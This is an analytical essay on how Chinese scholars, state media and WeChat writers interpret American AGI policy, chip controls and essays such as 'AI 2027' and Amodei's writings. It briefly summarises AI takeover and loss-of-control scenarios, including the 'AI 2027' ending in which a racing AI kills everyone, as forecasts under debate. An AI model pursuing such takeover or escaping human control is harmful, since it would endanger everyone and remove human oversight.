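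The writer also says that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to threaten American data centres with the same kind of force. Beijing would find such a threat harder to defend in public after this, but a newspaper editorial does not bind the government, and hackers do not have to defend themselves in public. American agencies already accuse Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of American power and water companies. If the agencies are right, Beijing could carry out some of this sabotage whatever its commentators think AGI is for.

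## The view that America is on a different road and that the dangers are shared

Not every Chinese scholar of American AI policy treats hostility to China as central to it. Some think that Americans have made a large and risky bet on AGI because of what they believe about the technology. Others worry less about why the Americans compete than about the consequences of governments treating every advance in AI as a matter of national security, which international relations scholars call securitisation. Most of these writers mention the chip controls, and at least one resents them, but they don't think the controls explain everything else.

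### Di Dongsheng on immortals and craftsmen

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, often exchanges views with officials at the state planning agency and the foreign and industry ministries. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, likens American AI research to the Daoist search for immortality. Di writes that Americans expect a large language model to become suddenly enlightened and godlike one day, matching or beating the best experts in every field and then improving itself faster and faster. He says they call this moment the singularity, fear that China will reach it first, and hope to win the whole contest by getting there themselves.

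Di says the Chinese have never really believed in gods. Under AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government, their companies build systems for particular jobs in mines, ports, hospitals and hotels, and earn money from customers instead of telling stories to investors. His model is the old craftsman who keeps getting better at his trade. He admired MegaRobo Technologies, a profitable robotics company whose automated laboratories run experiments around the clock for drug and chip makers. In its factory he found a café where two robot arms can make a thousand drinks a day and the human manager only restocks supplies.

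In Di's account, the Americans want something close to a decisive advantage. He describes what a superintelligence might eventually do as a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a simpler one. But he presents the Americans as anxious believers, and he thinks their belief is probably false. In his view, AI may keep approaching the singularity without ever reaching it. He suspects that the dream mostly comforts American companies whose Chinese rivals are overtaking them.

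He therefore expects a crash. The AI boom of 2025 reminded him of 1999, when he was a graduate student trying to sell "effective clicks" to internet companies. In his view, Nvidia was selling shovels in a gold rush, most of the famous AI companies had little prospect of profit, and Nvidia and its largest customers were propping up one another's orders and valuations. He predicted that the mania would peak and burst between 2026 and 2030, and advised investors to move into gold, silver and renminbi. It is too early to judge that prediction. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion, which is consistent with either a mania or a technology that works.

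Di advises Beijing to win customers in the rest of the world while the Americans pursue the singularity. American companies mostly keep their models closed, but Chinese companies publish theirs, which lets other countries "hitch a free ride" and frustrates American hopes of a monopoly. Di compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and he thinks that whoever gets their data and money will improve fastest. He therefore wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to make other countries adopt Chinese AI, from driverless cars to military systems, "even at a loss if necessary".

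This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Di praises Chinese companies for seeking profits from the start and mocks Americans for burning money on a distant goal, then tells Beijing to spend heavily on a distant goal of its own. His plan also weakens the official complaint about American hegemony, because a government that Chinese diplomats had pressed into buying Chinese AI could reasonably make the same complaint about China. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think-tank MERICS, who introduced the English translation of Di's essay, says Xi's faith in AI as a cure for the country's problems is no less messianic than the American pursuit of superintelligence. She thinks China may have an AI bubble too, though its economy can better tolerate waste and falling profits.

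Chinese companies do not all choose open source, although Di claims they do so "uniformly." In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay that draws on his 35 years in technology businesses, Graylin notes that ByteDance's Doubao, a chatbot with more than 100 million daily users, is closed, and that people inside Alibaba are arguing over whether giving models away costs too much revenue.

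Di agrees that Washington is trying to contain China but gives this little weight. He writes that Washington tried to choke China's chip supply but designed the sanctions badly and ended up spurring a Chinese alternative. He describes the contest in terms from Mao's writing on the war against Japan, with a stalemate now and a counterattack probably within five years. He may be too confident, because Huawei depended on stockpiled foreign memory chips at the time.

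### Lu Chuanying's two roads

Lu Chuanying, vice dean of the politics school at Tongji University in Shanghai, draws a similar contrast without the mockery. Lu (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins by noting that nobody can say which method will lead to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society, and that leading researchers such as Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagree about whether large models can get there. Left to the market, companies tend to concentrate on one method. Lu thinks governments therefore have to keep the search affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe for a long time. He reads American and Chinese policy as two answers to that problem.

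Lu calls the American answer "model-centric". AGI is the final goal, and a handful of large companies concentrate money and computing power on making models more capable, hoping that leading the technology will let them set the world's standards. The government plans, pays for basic research and regulates safety. Lu thinks this road is good for breakthroughs and gives America an edge in the short run. Its great risk is lock-in, because if everyone has bet on larger models and those stop improving, there is little else to switch to. Putting so much computing power and data in a few companies also makes the ethical and security problems worse.

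Lu says China is on a "general-purpose infrastructure path". On this path, AGI is a basic capability that the country builds into its economy, and the state leads the coordination. It sets up computing networks and data systems, opens places where companies can try out AI, and leaves room for several technical methods. Lu credits this path with stability and control. Its drawbacks are that coordination gets steadily more expensive and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

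Lu declines to rank the two roads. He considers each a rational choice given the country's institutions, stage of development and aims. He mentions without complaint that Washington uses export controls, among other tools, to keep its technology a generation ahead. In *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (2026), a summary of his remarks at the Shanghai Forum, he adds that most forecasts of AGI are too optimistic and that the two roads may converge. He also says that governments should guide "technological paradigms". This doesn't fit easily with the essay, where he says the state should not choose technologies in place of the market.

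The contrast is now common. Caixin Global's *The US China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a commentary in a leading Chinese business publication, draws it too. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* compares China's aim to supplying electricity or water rather than winning a race. Some prominent Americans agree. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, has criticised his own country in an op-ed for its narrow focus on AGI. CSET agrees with him that this focus distracts American companies from practical uses, but warns against concluding that China has given up the more ambitious work.

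### What the American documents contain

Lu's history of American policy is weaker than his discussion of the two roads. He writes that the United States "began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI as early as 2016", and lists documents from the Obama administration to the second Trump administration as steps in one strategy. CISS's Chinese text of the essay uses 系统性布局, a planner's phrase for positioning resources in advance.

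Obama's officials did nothing of the kind in the 2016 report he cites, the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They discussed AGI, which they called "General AI" and defined as a "notional future AI system" at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. But they agreed with private experts that nobody would build one for "at least decades". They wrote that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the worries were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for long-term research.

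Their recommendations on the subject were about monitoring the technology rather than building it. They said a subcommittee should track progress and report on milestones, the government should follow the state of AI in other countries, and companies should keep officials informed. Researchers suggested a robot able to do the full range of housework as well as a person as one milestone.

*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), an update from Trump's first term, supports Lu better. It names "general-purpose AI" as a long-term goal of federally funded research, meaning systems with the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence. (The phrase here means AGI, whereas some translators of Chinese use it to avoid suggesting AGI.) But the plan gives the goal only one paragraph, in a series of research topics that also includes perception and robots, and sets out no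 programme for reaching it. It reports that most researchers thought general AI was "still decades away".

Lu gets the order of events wrong on Stargate. He says the Stargate Initiative was the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) is dated 14 January. It told the defence and energy secretaries to look for federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres, according to Mondaq's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership*. Trump announced Stargate a week later, after Biden had left office.

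Stargate was also not a government programme. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. Lu understandably treated it as state policy. Nolan's *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (2025) reports that Trump announced it himself, and a photograph with the article shows him in the Roosevelt Room with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies also promised a "strategic capability" for national security and said they meant to build AGI.

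Lu's later examples, the AI Action Plan (which he counts as an executive order) and the Genesis Mission, give his argument little support, since neither is a programme to build AGI.

Lu's model-centric road is therefore a good description of what the largest American companies are doing but a poor one of what four administrations planned. He accuses nobody of malice, yet a reader who trusted his chronology would think that Washington had pursued AGI steadily for ten years. In her ChinaTalk essay, Zhang complained that analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated American plan, and even Lu's mild essay contains one.

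He also oversimplifies China's approach by overlooking the new five-year plan's clause about exploring paths to 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes that clause together with the next sentence, which calls for "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). Since the planners had a separate term for versatile models, they probably meant something more ambitious by 通用人工智能. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu also held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and these companies are unlikely all to be focused on practical uses of AI with no interest in AGI.

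### Xiao Qian on securitisation

Lu's essay also appeared in the Tsinghua collection that includes Qi Haotian's. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) produced the collection and has held 14 rounds of track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between scholars and former officials) on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, opens the collection with an essay she wrote before Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

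Xiao argues that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, so that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates and officials justify export controls, investment limits and technology alliances on grounds of national security. She grants that AI has great economic and military importance and that no major power wants to fall behind. But she objects that if this rhetoric leads officials to see every advance as one country's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult "precisely when it is most necessary". An American politician who proposed joint testing with the Chinese would seem to be helping the other side.

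She gives two examples of dangers that neither country can manage alone, both from the international safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI helps people find software vulnerabilities faster and makes cyberattacks easier. A government may then mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation. AI may also help small groups or even individuals do dangerous biological work that once required a state laboratory. Like Qi, she fears that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand.

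Xiao wants more talks among experts, better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of how to test models, and steps to build confidence over military AI and cyber security. She does not ask Washington to lift its chip controls first. In CISS's Chinese text she uses 遏制, the usual word for containment, and asks only that Americans not see every question of AI governance in terms of containment. She seems to accept that containment exists and to want safety kept separate from it.

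In her essay she asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing comparable of Beijing, though Chinese officials treat AI as a security issue too, as their ban on mineral exports and the state security minister's articles show. She also names no safety work that talk of a race has prevented. A good example came a few months later, when Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development partly on the ground that China might overtake America.

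She also claims, from personal experience, that Chinese and American experts share many of the same fears. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives her some support. It collects remarks by three leading scientists, most of them in Chinese and many from speeches to purely Chinese audiences, which makes it less likely that they were meant to please foreigners. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

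Their actions vary more. Zhou's laboratory does some of the best safety research in China, while Huang's academy does little. Huang has since said that building stronger shields is better than blunting the spear.

### Sun Chenghao's plan for the nuclear agreement

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, starts from Xi and Biden's agreement in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. He calls this a clear red line and suggests two ways to build on it.

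The two governments could ask other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the same principle, take it to the United Nations, and later extend it to powerful conventional weapons, after scholars in track-two talks had worked out which ones to include. Britain and France would be easy to persuade, since they made a similar commitment jointly with the United States in 2022, but Russia would be harder.

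They could also make the principle more precise. Sun proposes that experts divide a nuclear weapons system, and the crises in which a government might use it, into steps of deployment and decision, then look for the risks of using AI at each step. This is the better idea, because a president might keep sole authority to launch while relying completely on an AI system that reported incoming missiles, and a promise about human control would not limit that reliance. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and may not be desirable, so he wants the two countries to settle on limits both can accept.

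Sun advises against rushing into detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are secret, verification is hard and trust is low. He expects more from civilian subjects. The two countries could first develop a shared way of classifying and assessing AI risks, including loss of control over advanced systems and AI that helps terrorists, and then move on to unemployment, disaster forecasting and disease. Sun hopes this would turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". Cooperation on some of the later items, such as AI for climate modelling, would be pleasant but would do little to reduce any danger that the rivalry creates.

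### Where they part from the charge of containment, and from each other

Di and Lu trace much of what Americans do to a theory about how AI will develop, and that theory could change. If making models larger stopped improving them, Di would expect the American frenzy to collapse, and Lu would expect a painful search for another method. Writers who see American policy as containment would expect the chip controls to stay, because their purpose of restricting China doesn't depend on what Americans think about AGI.

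Xiao and Sun say little about American motives. They focus on which subjects the two governments can keep out of the contest, and their argument would hold even if Washington did mean to contain China. In September 2026 Xiao attributed Amodei's plan to a wish to protect his company from Chinese competitors, but in her essay for the collection she treats "winning the race" as a way of thinking that Americans could give up.

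Di thinks Americans have misunderstood AI, but he differs from Lu and Xiao, who would like less rivalry. He wants China to beat the Americans by selling more, and he proposes no cooperation. His fears are domestic. He expects AI to destroy jobs without creating new ones and to divide humanity into those who control AI and those it controls, and he predicts that governments will give the most to the people they fear most.

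They also disagree about how soon the danger will come. If Di is right that the singularity may never arrive, racing towards it mainly wastes money, and there is little reason to negotiate about systems that escape control. Xiao's argument depends on advanced AI becoming dangerous fairly soon. Her examples of cyberattacks and biological weapons would hold even without AGI, so she could accept Lu's doubts about the timetable, but her worry about loss of control becomes less urgent the more persuasive Di is.

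### Whether safety cooperation can survive chip controls

The most important dispute for policy is whether Washington can ask for China's help with safety while refusing to sell it the best chips.

The best Chinese case that cooperation can survive the rivalry draws on the recent record and on the Cold War. Sun points to the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, and to the nuclear agreement six months later. Beijing took part even though American chip controls had been in force since 2022 and were getting tighter. He adds that after Trump returned to office, the two governments still said at Busan in 2025 that they would cooperate on AI, so both American parties seem to see the need for it.

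Dong Ting, another fellow at the centre, describes in CISS's Chinese text how Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after diplomats in the Cuban missile crisis had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important letter from Khrushchev. Leaders used the line in the Middle East war of 1967 and again in the 1970s. It settled none of their quarrels, but it gave them a few hours before they had to react. Dong is writing about faked videos, not chips. But Western countries embargoed technology to the Soviet Union throughout those years, so two governments can keep a line open while one denies the other technology.

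The opposing case begins with Li Yuhua's warning about a joint slowdown policed by inspectors. Li did not go this far, but an honest inventory of China's AI chips would also show American officials which ones had got past the export controls, so China would be helping to enforce the controls against itself. Any government would be reluctant to accept that, however much it feared losing control of AI.

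Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives a second reason. In an interview the university published, she argues that further American pressure on Chinese models would bring about what Washington fears most. Chinese companies, which now mostly try to catch up with closed American models, would instead compete by building a worldwide community around open ones. This would also hurt safety talks, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and the two governments would have less they could control by agreement.

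Alvin Graylin makes the American version of this case, writing that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening". He explains the two roads with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. He says America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself and may end up with nothing, while China collects hares, the practical uses of AI. He wants both countries to hunt hares for now and pursue the stag together later. But the game assumes that a lone hunter fails, and nobody knows whether one country could build superintelligence alone. If it could, America would not be foolish to try, and China would have to worry that America might succeed.

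The Chinese optimists are right about cooperation that does not depend on how many chips each country has. Hotlines, accident reports and promises about nuclear weapons work just as well between unequal powers, and the two governments' agreements up to the summer of 2026 were of this kind. Even here the evidence is thin. CISS describes the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026 as a resumption, so the Geneva talks had lapsed, and chips may have been one reason. The new agreement came after Washington loosened its chip controls, but the 2024 agreements came while it was tightening them, so the timing does little to show whether the controls hinder cooperation.

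The pessimists are right that limits on the most capable models would favour whoever was ahead. Qi warns in the same collection that recognising a common risk does not remove mutual suspicion. Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes a cap on how powerful models may become, so they have no answer to the problem Amodei raised in September 2026 of how to get China to slow down as well.

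## What Chinese readers are told of American superintelligence scenarios

Xiao Qian and her colleagues read American policy papers for work. Many more people in China learn what Americans think about superintelligence from technology accounts on WeChat, which publish quick summaries of whatever Silicon Valley is discussing. Some of the essays they summarise argue openly that America needs a lead its rivals could not overcome. Chinese officials almost never accuse Washington of wanting such a lead, so the full essays would give a reader better evidence for the charge than the state press does. But the summaries usually leave out much of what the Americans wrote about China.

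### What the Americans wrote about China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" appeared on 4 June 2024 and predicts AGI as soon as 2027, according to the American site Lawfare. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, when it defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks the lead would matter even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and missile launchers and swarms of tiny drones could disable them. He concludes that "the United States must win". He expects the Chinese Communist Party to compete seriously once it "wakes up to AGI", by building power plants faster than America can and stealing American algorithms.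 He finds a safety treaty with Beijing fanciful, and wants democracies to keep a healthy lead and America to enforce safety rules on everyone else. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he expects Washington to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. Congress would spend trillions, the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks this need not be literal nationalisation, and might look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing.

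*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise Chinese AI research and gathers chips at a nuclear power station. Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model early in 2027, and the American president responds with cyberattacks. His advisers persuade him not to nationalise OpenBrain, since that would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August his officials have a plan to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry, and have asked the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. Beijing tries and fails to open arms control talks. In October a committee of officials and executives takes over supervision of OpenBrain. The story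 then has two endings. If the Americans race on, their AI kills everyone. If they slow down, they merge their leading projects, a small committee ends up with power over humanity's future, and America makes a favourable deal with China's weaker superintelligence. In the online summary, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect such a race to end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". They present the story as a forecast and do not recommend either ending.

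Aschenbrenner expects Washington to take control of America's AI companies. In *AI 2027*, Beijing takes control of China's first, while Washington hesitates. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's predictions and found that most of those about technology were holding up. But by the spring of 2026, contrary to what Aschenbrenner predicted, the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, and Washington had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or beyond.

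Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" came out on 26 January 2026 and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. It describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rival governments will sabotage one another's AI projects.

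### Duff's count of 61 Chinese pieces

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, collected mainland coverage of these four essays during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He found 61 pieces, and AI Frontiers published his findings in May 2026.

| Essay | Chinese pieces | Likely readership | Share mentioning US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given separately |
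| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given separately |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | Over a million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | Over a million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | | 43% |

These percentages rest on small numbers, since 43 per cent of 61 is only 26 pieces. About a dozen of those must have been on "AI 2027" and about four on Amodei's essay, which leaves roughly ten of the nineteen pieces on the other two. So Chinese writers mentioned the rivalry about half the time or more for all the essays except Amodei's, probably because of how the texts are built. A writer retelling "AI 2027" has to include DeepCent, which is half the plot. Amodei goes through a series of dangers, and a writer can drop the passages on the Party without leaving an obvious gap. Writers who did mention the competition almost always did so in passing.

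Duff classed 85 per cent of the pieces as neutral, meaning the writer took no position on the essay's content. About nine writers did take one. Duff describes the overall pattern as serious, sympathetic engagement. But most of the pieces were summaries, and a writer can summarise an argument without believing it, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the writers agreed with the essay.

The readership estimates are also uncertain, because one person may have opened several pieces. Most pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew the most views, with nearly 200,000 for threads on "AI 2027" and nearly 280,000 for those on Amodei's essay. A million views is not many in a country of 1.4 billion, though the readers probably included a large share of the people who work on AI.

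The best pieces came from two WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). Each has millions of followers, and larger sites regularly republish their articles. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared, comparing the power of AGI to a sword hanging over humanity. Its writer called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though he campaigns for chip controls against China. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front had already gone over a cliff.

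Lawfare had reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis of his essays, "Situational Awareness." About a year after he published them, Chinese media returned to the essays because the fund had done so well, so some Chinese readers probably first encountered them as investment advice.

State-linked outlets gave the four essays little coverage. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of them, and a state-backed think-tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Duff found no other discussion from state-linked sources. All four essays were freely accessible in mainland China.

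He also compared what writers kept with what they left out. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a prominent financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat but kept the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A headhunting company's translator turned "CCP" into "large state entities". The account 硅星GenAI discussed the misuse of AI to seize power without saying that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind.

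People who read only these versions would learn that Amodei feared AI could help somebody take total power, but not that he meant their own rulers. He would seem worried about dangers that everyone shares, as do the experts Xiao describes meeting. Some of the Chinese public's sense that Americans and Chinese fear the same things may come from this editing.

### The first four days of "AI 2027"

A smaller study, which Duff cites, followed the Chinese reception of "AI 2027" from 4 to 7 April 2025, just after its release. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and found nine items.

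The most prominent Chinese article on the AI 2027 scenario was by AI Era, which posted it on WeChat less than a day after the scenario's release. Sina Finance, a large commercial site, and The Paper then carried it. According to its headline, superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and people would become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. AI Era gave a timeline of eight entries, starting with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 and ending in December 2027, when humans have only a few months left to control their future. The entries on AI models are fairly faithful to the scenario, but the fictional Chinese company DeepCent, China's theft of an American model and the race between the two governments are all missing. The article closed with American critics who found the forecast unrealistic.

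AI Era's headline listed the 71-page forecast as 76 pages long, and several of the other items repeated the mistake. Their writers probably copied from one another, so the nine items represent fewer than nine separate decisions about what to cut. The same is likely true of Duff's 61, since many sites republish the same accounts.

Writers with small audiences were bolder. On Juejin, a site popular with programmers, one blogger presented the scenario as "a science fiction article" and then retold nearly all of it, including the theft of the American model and the danger to Taiwan. Two weeks later the post had 24 views. A blogger called Liu Wei described Chinese spies stealing American models and Chinese AI betraying its makers, but thinly disguised China as "East Big" (东大). The researchers wondered whether he lived outside the mainland, because he used a blogging service that is difficult to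 run there. On Tencent News, another blogger kept the line in which China "wakes up" in mid-2026, joking that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule, but left out the rest of the rivalry.

The Zhihu thread was the one place where many people discussed China at length. By 7 April it had more than 36 replies and about 155,000 views. Many commenters objected that the Americans had cast China as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by that user's figure, 28 per cent of OpenAI were Chinese immigrants. Others dismissed the forecast as half science fiction, or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Some criticised its treatment of chip controls, and a few wanted Beijing to be more hawkish in return. One contributor, Hu Yiming, placed the forecast within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people connected with OpenAI.

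These users had evidently read the full English original. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views. The users mostly complained about American hostility, as people who see American policy as containment do. According to the researchers, nobody in the thread accused the United States of wanting superintelligence in order to dictate terms to China, although one of the endings comes close to that kind of American dominance.

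### Government control of American laboratories

Few Chinese writers seem to have discussed directly whether Washington would nationalise American AI laboratories, and neither study describes an article on the subject. In one example from the smaller study, an account on the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes, with Chinese subtitles, of a three-hour interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned two of the people behind "AI 2027". The excerpt ended before the sections called "Race with China" and "Nationalization vs Private Anarchy", and the researchers did not find the rest on the account's page.

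Some of the thirteen pieces on "Situational Awareness" very probably mentioned the government project, since Aschenbrenner gives it a whole chapter. Duff doesn't report how they handled it.

Two Chinese texts come closer, though neither is about these scenarios. The CCID expert who drew favourable lessons from the proposed American Manhattan Project did not ask who would own or command the companies. Hu Dingkun, in a commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*, complained about foreigners' access to American models and did not discuss nationalisation.

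It is hard to tell why the subject comes up so rarely. In "AI 2027" Beijing nationalises its AI companies and Washington does not, so an honest retelling of that part would have to describe a plan of Xi's that does not exist. Chinese readers may also find it unremarkable that a government would direct a strategic industry. The gap affects how they judge American motives. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, feared that a company would control AGI. A reader who knew that Aschenbrenner expects the American national security agencies to run the project might worry about the American government instead, which would be much closer to the charge that America seeks decisive advantage.

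### Why the writers left China out

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of the cuts without instructions from the state. He points out that anyone in China could open the originals, and that some of the pieces dealt with China directly. The researchers who studied the first days of "AI 2027" similarly thought writers were censoring themselves, dropping passages that might lose them their accounts or worse. They added that official censors care most about material that could bring crowds together, and that most of these posts had very few readers.

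Duff suggests lack of interest as a further reason, because readers of technology news want to hear about the latest models more than about geopolitics. This may well explain why "Superintelligence Strategy", which is largely about deterrence, attracted only six pieces. It cannot explain why Wall Street News translated almost all of a very long essay but left out the paragraph on the Party, since an editor who thought politics bored readers would have cut much more. Lack of interest also fits poorly with the discussion on Zhihu, where users could discuss anything in "AI 2027" but kept returning to its treatment of China.

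It is harder to tell whether the cuts came from an outlet's policy or a writer's own caution. AI Era credited its article on "AI 2027" to its editorial department, so its cuts may reflect the account's policy rather than one writer's caution. Sina Finance and The Paper received a text that already omitted China. They may have chosen it because it was safe, or may never have compared it with the original.

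A direct order from the authorities is the least likely explanation, because it would have produced more uniform results, and 26 of the 61 pieces mentioned the competition. Writers also do not avoid every unpleasant American idea about China. AI Era left out the request by officials in "AI 2027" for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, but Chinese news sites put the CNAS analyst's talk of such strikes in their headlines. American threats to China are an acceptable subject. It is riskier to portray the Party as a thief of American technology or as a tyranny that AI might make permanent, and the cuts to Amodei's essay closely match this.

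Self-censorship on that narrower subject, partly a matter of editors' habit, is therefore the best explanation for the sharpest cuts. Lack of interest probably explains many of the milder ones. This is an inference from the texts, since neither group of researchers reports asking the writers.

Both samples also include only posts that were still online when Duff searched in 2026. If censors or nervous authors had deleted the angriest or frankest pieces on "Situational Awareness" in 2024, the coverage would look milder than it was. Duff also sorted the posts himself, and deciding which were "neutral" is a matter of judgement.

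The samples offer even less evidence about officials. Zhang reports that Beijing's political analysts read the American originals, so the cuts probably keep more from the public than from the government's advisers. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI regulation, has described how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and feed them into rule-making. Duff cites him to suggest that the writers at AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers in this way. That is plausible, but Duff does not trace any rule or official statement to one of their articles.

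### After the official attacks of September 2026

Duff concluded in May that China had "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. He also found that nobody was systematically politicising the essays. Four months later Amodei published another essay, asking companies to slow down, and *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook.

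Fewer than one in five of the Chinese pieces on Amodei's January essay mentioned competition between China and the United States. In September, Global Times told its English-language readers that he had mentioned China 12 times, and built its report around those passages, which were about chips and widening the American lead. The January essay's passages on a totalitarian nightmare would have been much riskier to repeat.

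Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a more authoritative statement. The Bulgarian news site Vesti, relaying *Newsweek*, reports that he listed six main risks from AI and put political security first. He warned that hostile forces could use models outside China's control to spread false and harmful messages. His list also included limits on technology exports. As reported, it mostly concerned existing AI and mentioned neither superintelligence nor an American plan to reach it first.

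The 2025 study of "AI 2027" proposed three signs that Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a critical security matter: more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter and more uniform limits on discussion at home, and an approved message about China's AI abilities and ambitions. Duff found none of the four essays blocked when he looked, and nobody seems to have repeated his check since September. Discussion at home did not become uniform. Zhang reports that Liu Shengyu's post about Anthropic was still online on 18 September, and that the technology and business sites Huxiu and 36Kr had covered it sympathetically. Huxiu also carried Li Yuhua's quite different argument that the proposed slowdown was a trap for China. Official writers have produced something like an approved message, but it concerns Amodei's motives and foreign threats, not whether AGI is close or what China would do with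 it.

Duff's main conclusion, that state outlets have no agreed account of transformative AI, still holds, but those outlets now have a fairly consistent account of why one prominent American wants to slow it down. His finding that nobody was politicising the essays no longer holds for Amodei, whose September essay drew a political attack from a state newspaper within a day.

The sympathy readers showed in January seems to have weakened too. Zhang reports that in September commenters on Zhihu, the social platform Xiaohongshu and Liu's own blog overwhelmingly sided with Liu, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist and stale. But they were responding to an attack on Anthropic that many of the January readers may never have seen. Nobody has counted the coverage of the September essay as Duff counted that of the earlier ones, so we can only guess at the size of the change.

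Self-censorship certainly continued, since Liu cut short his own remark about communism but left up his attack on an American company.

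## Whether public statements show what Beijing believes

Nearly all the evidence about Chinese views of American AGI policy comes from what officials, editors and scholars chose to publish. Analysts disagree about how well this public record reflects what leaders believe, because leaders can publish claims they don't believe and some of their views may go unpublished in China.

Some analysts think Beijing's talk of containment and hegemony is mostly diplomacy and domestic messaging, and that Xi Jinping and his colleagues regard AGI as neither near nor decisive. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke lean this way, writing in The Wire China that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and that it is unclear whether they even want it. Other analysts suspect that the leaders are more worried than they admit, or have recently become so. Matthew Johnson hinted at this when he wrote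 that AGI had "quietly" become central to Beijing's strategy. These can be called the unworried and worried readings.

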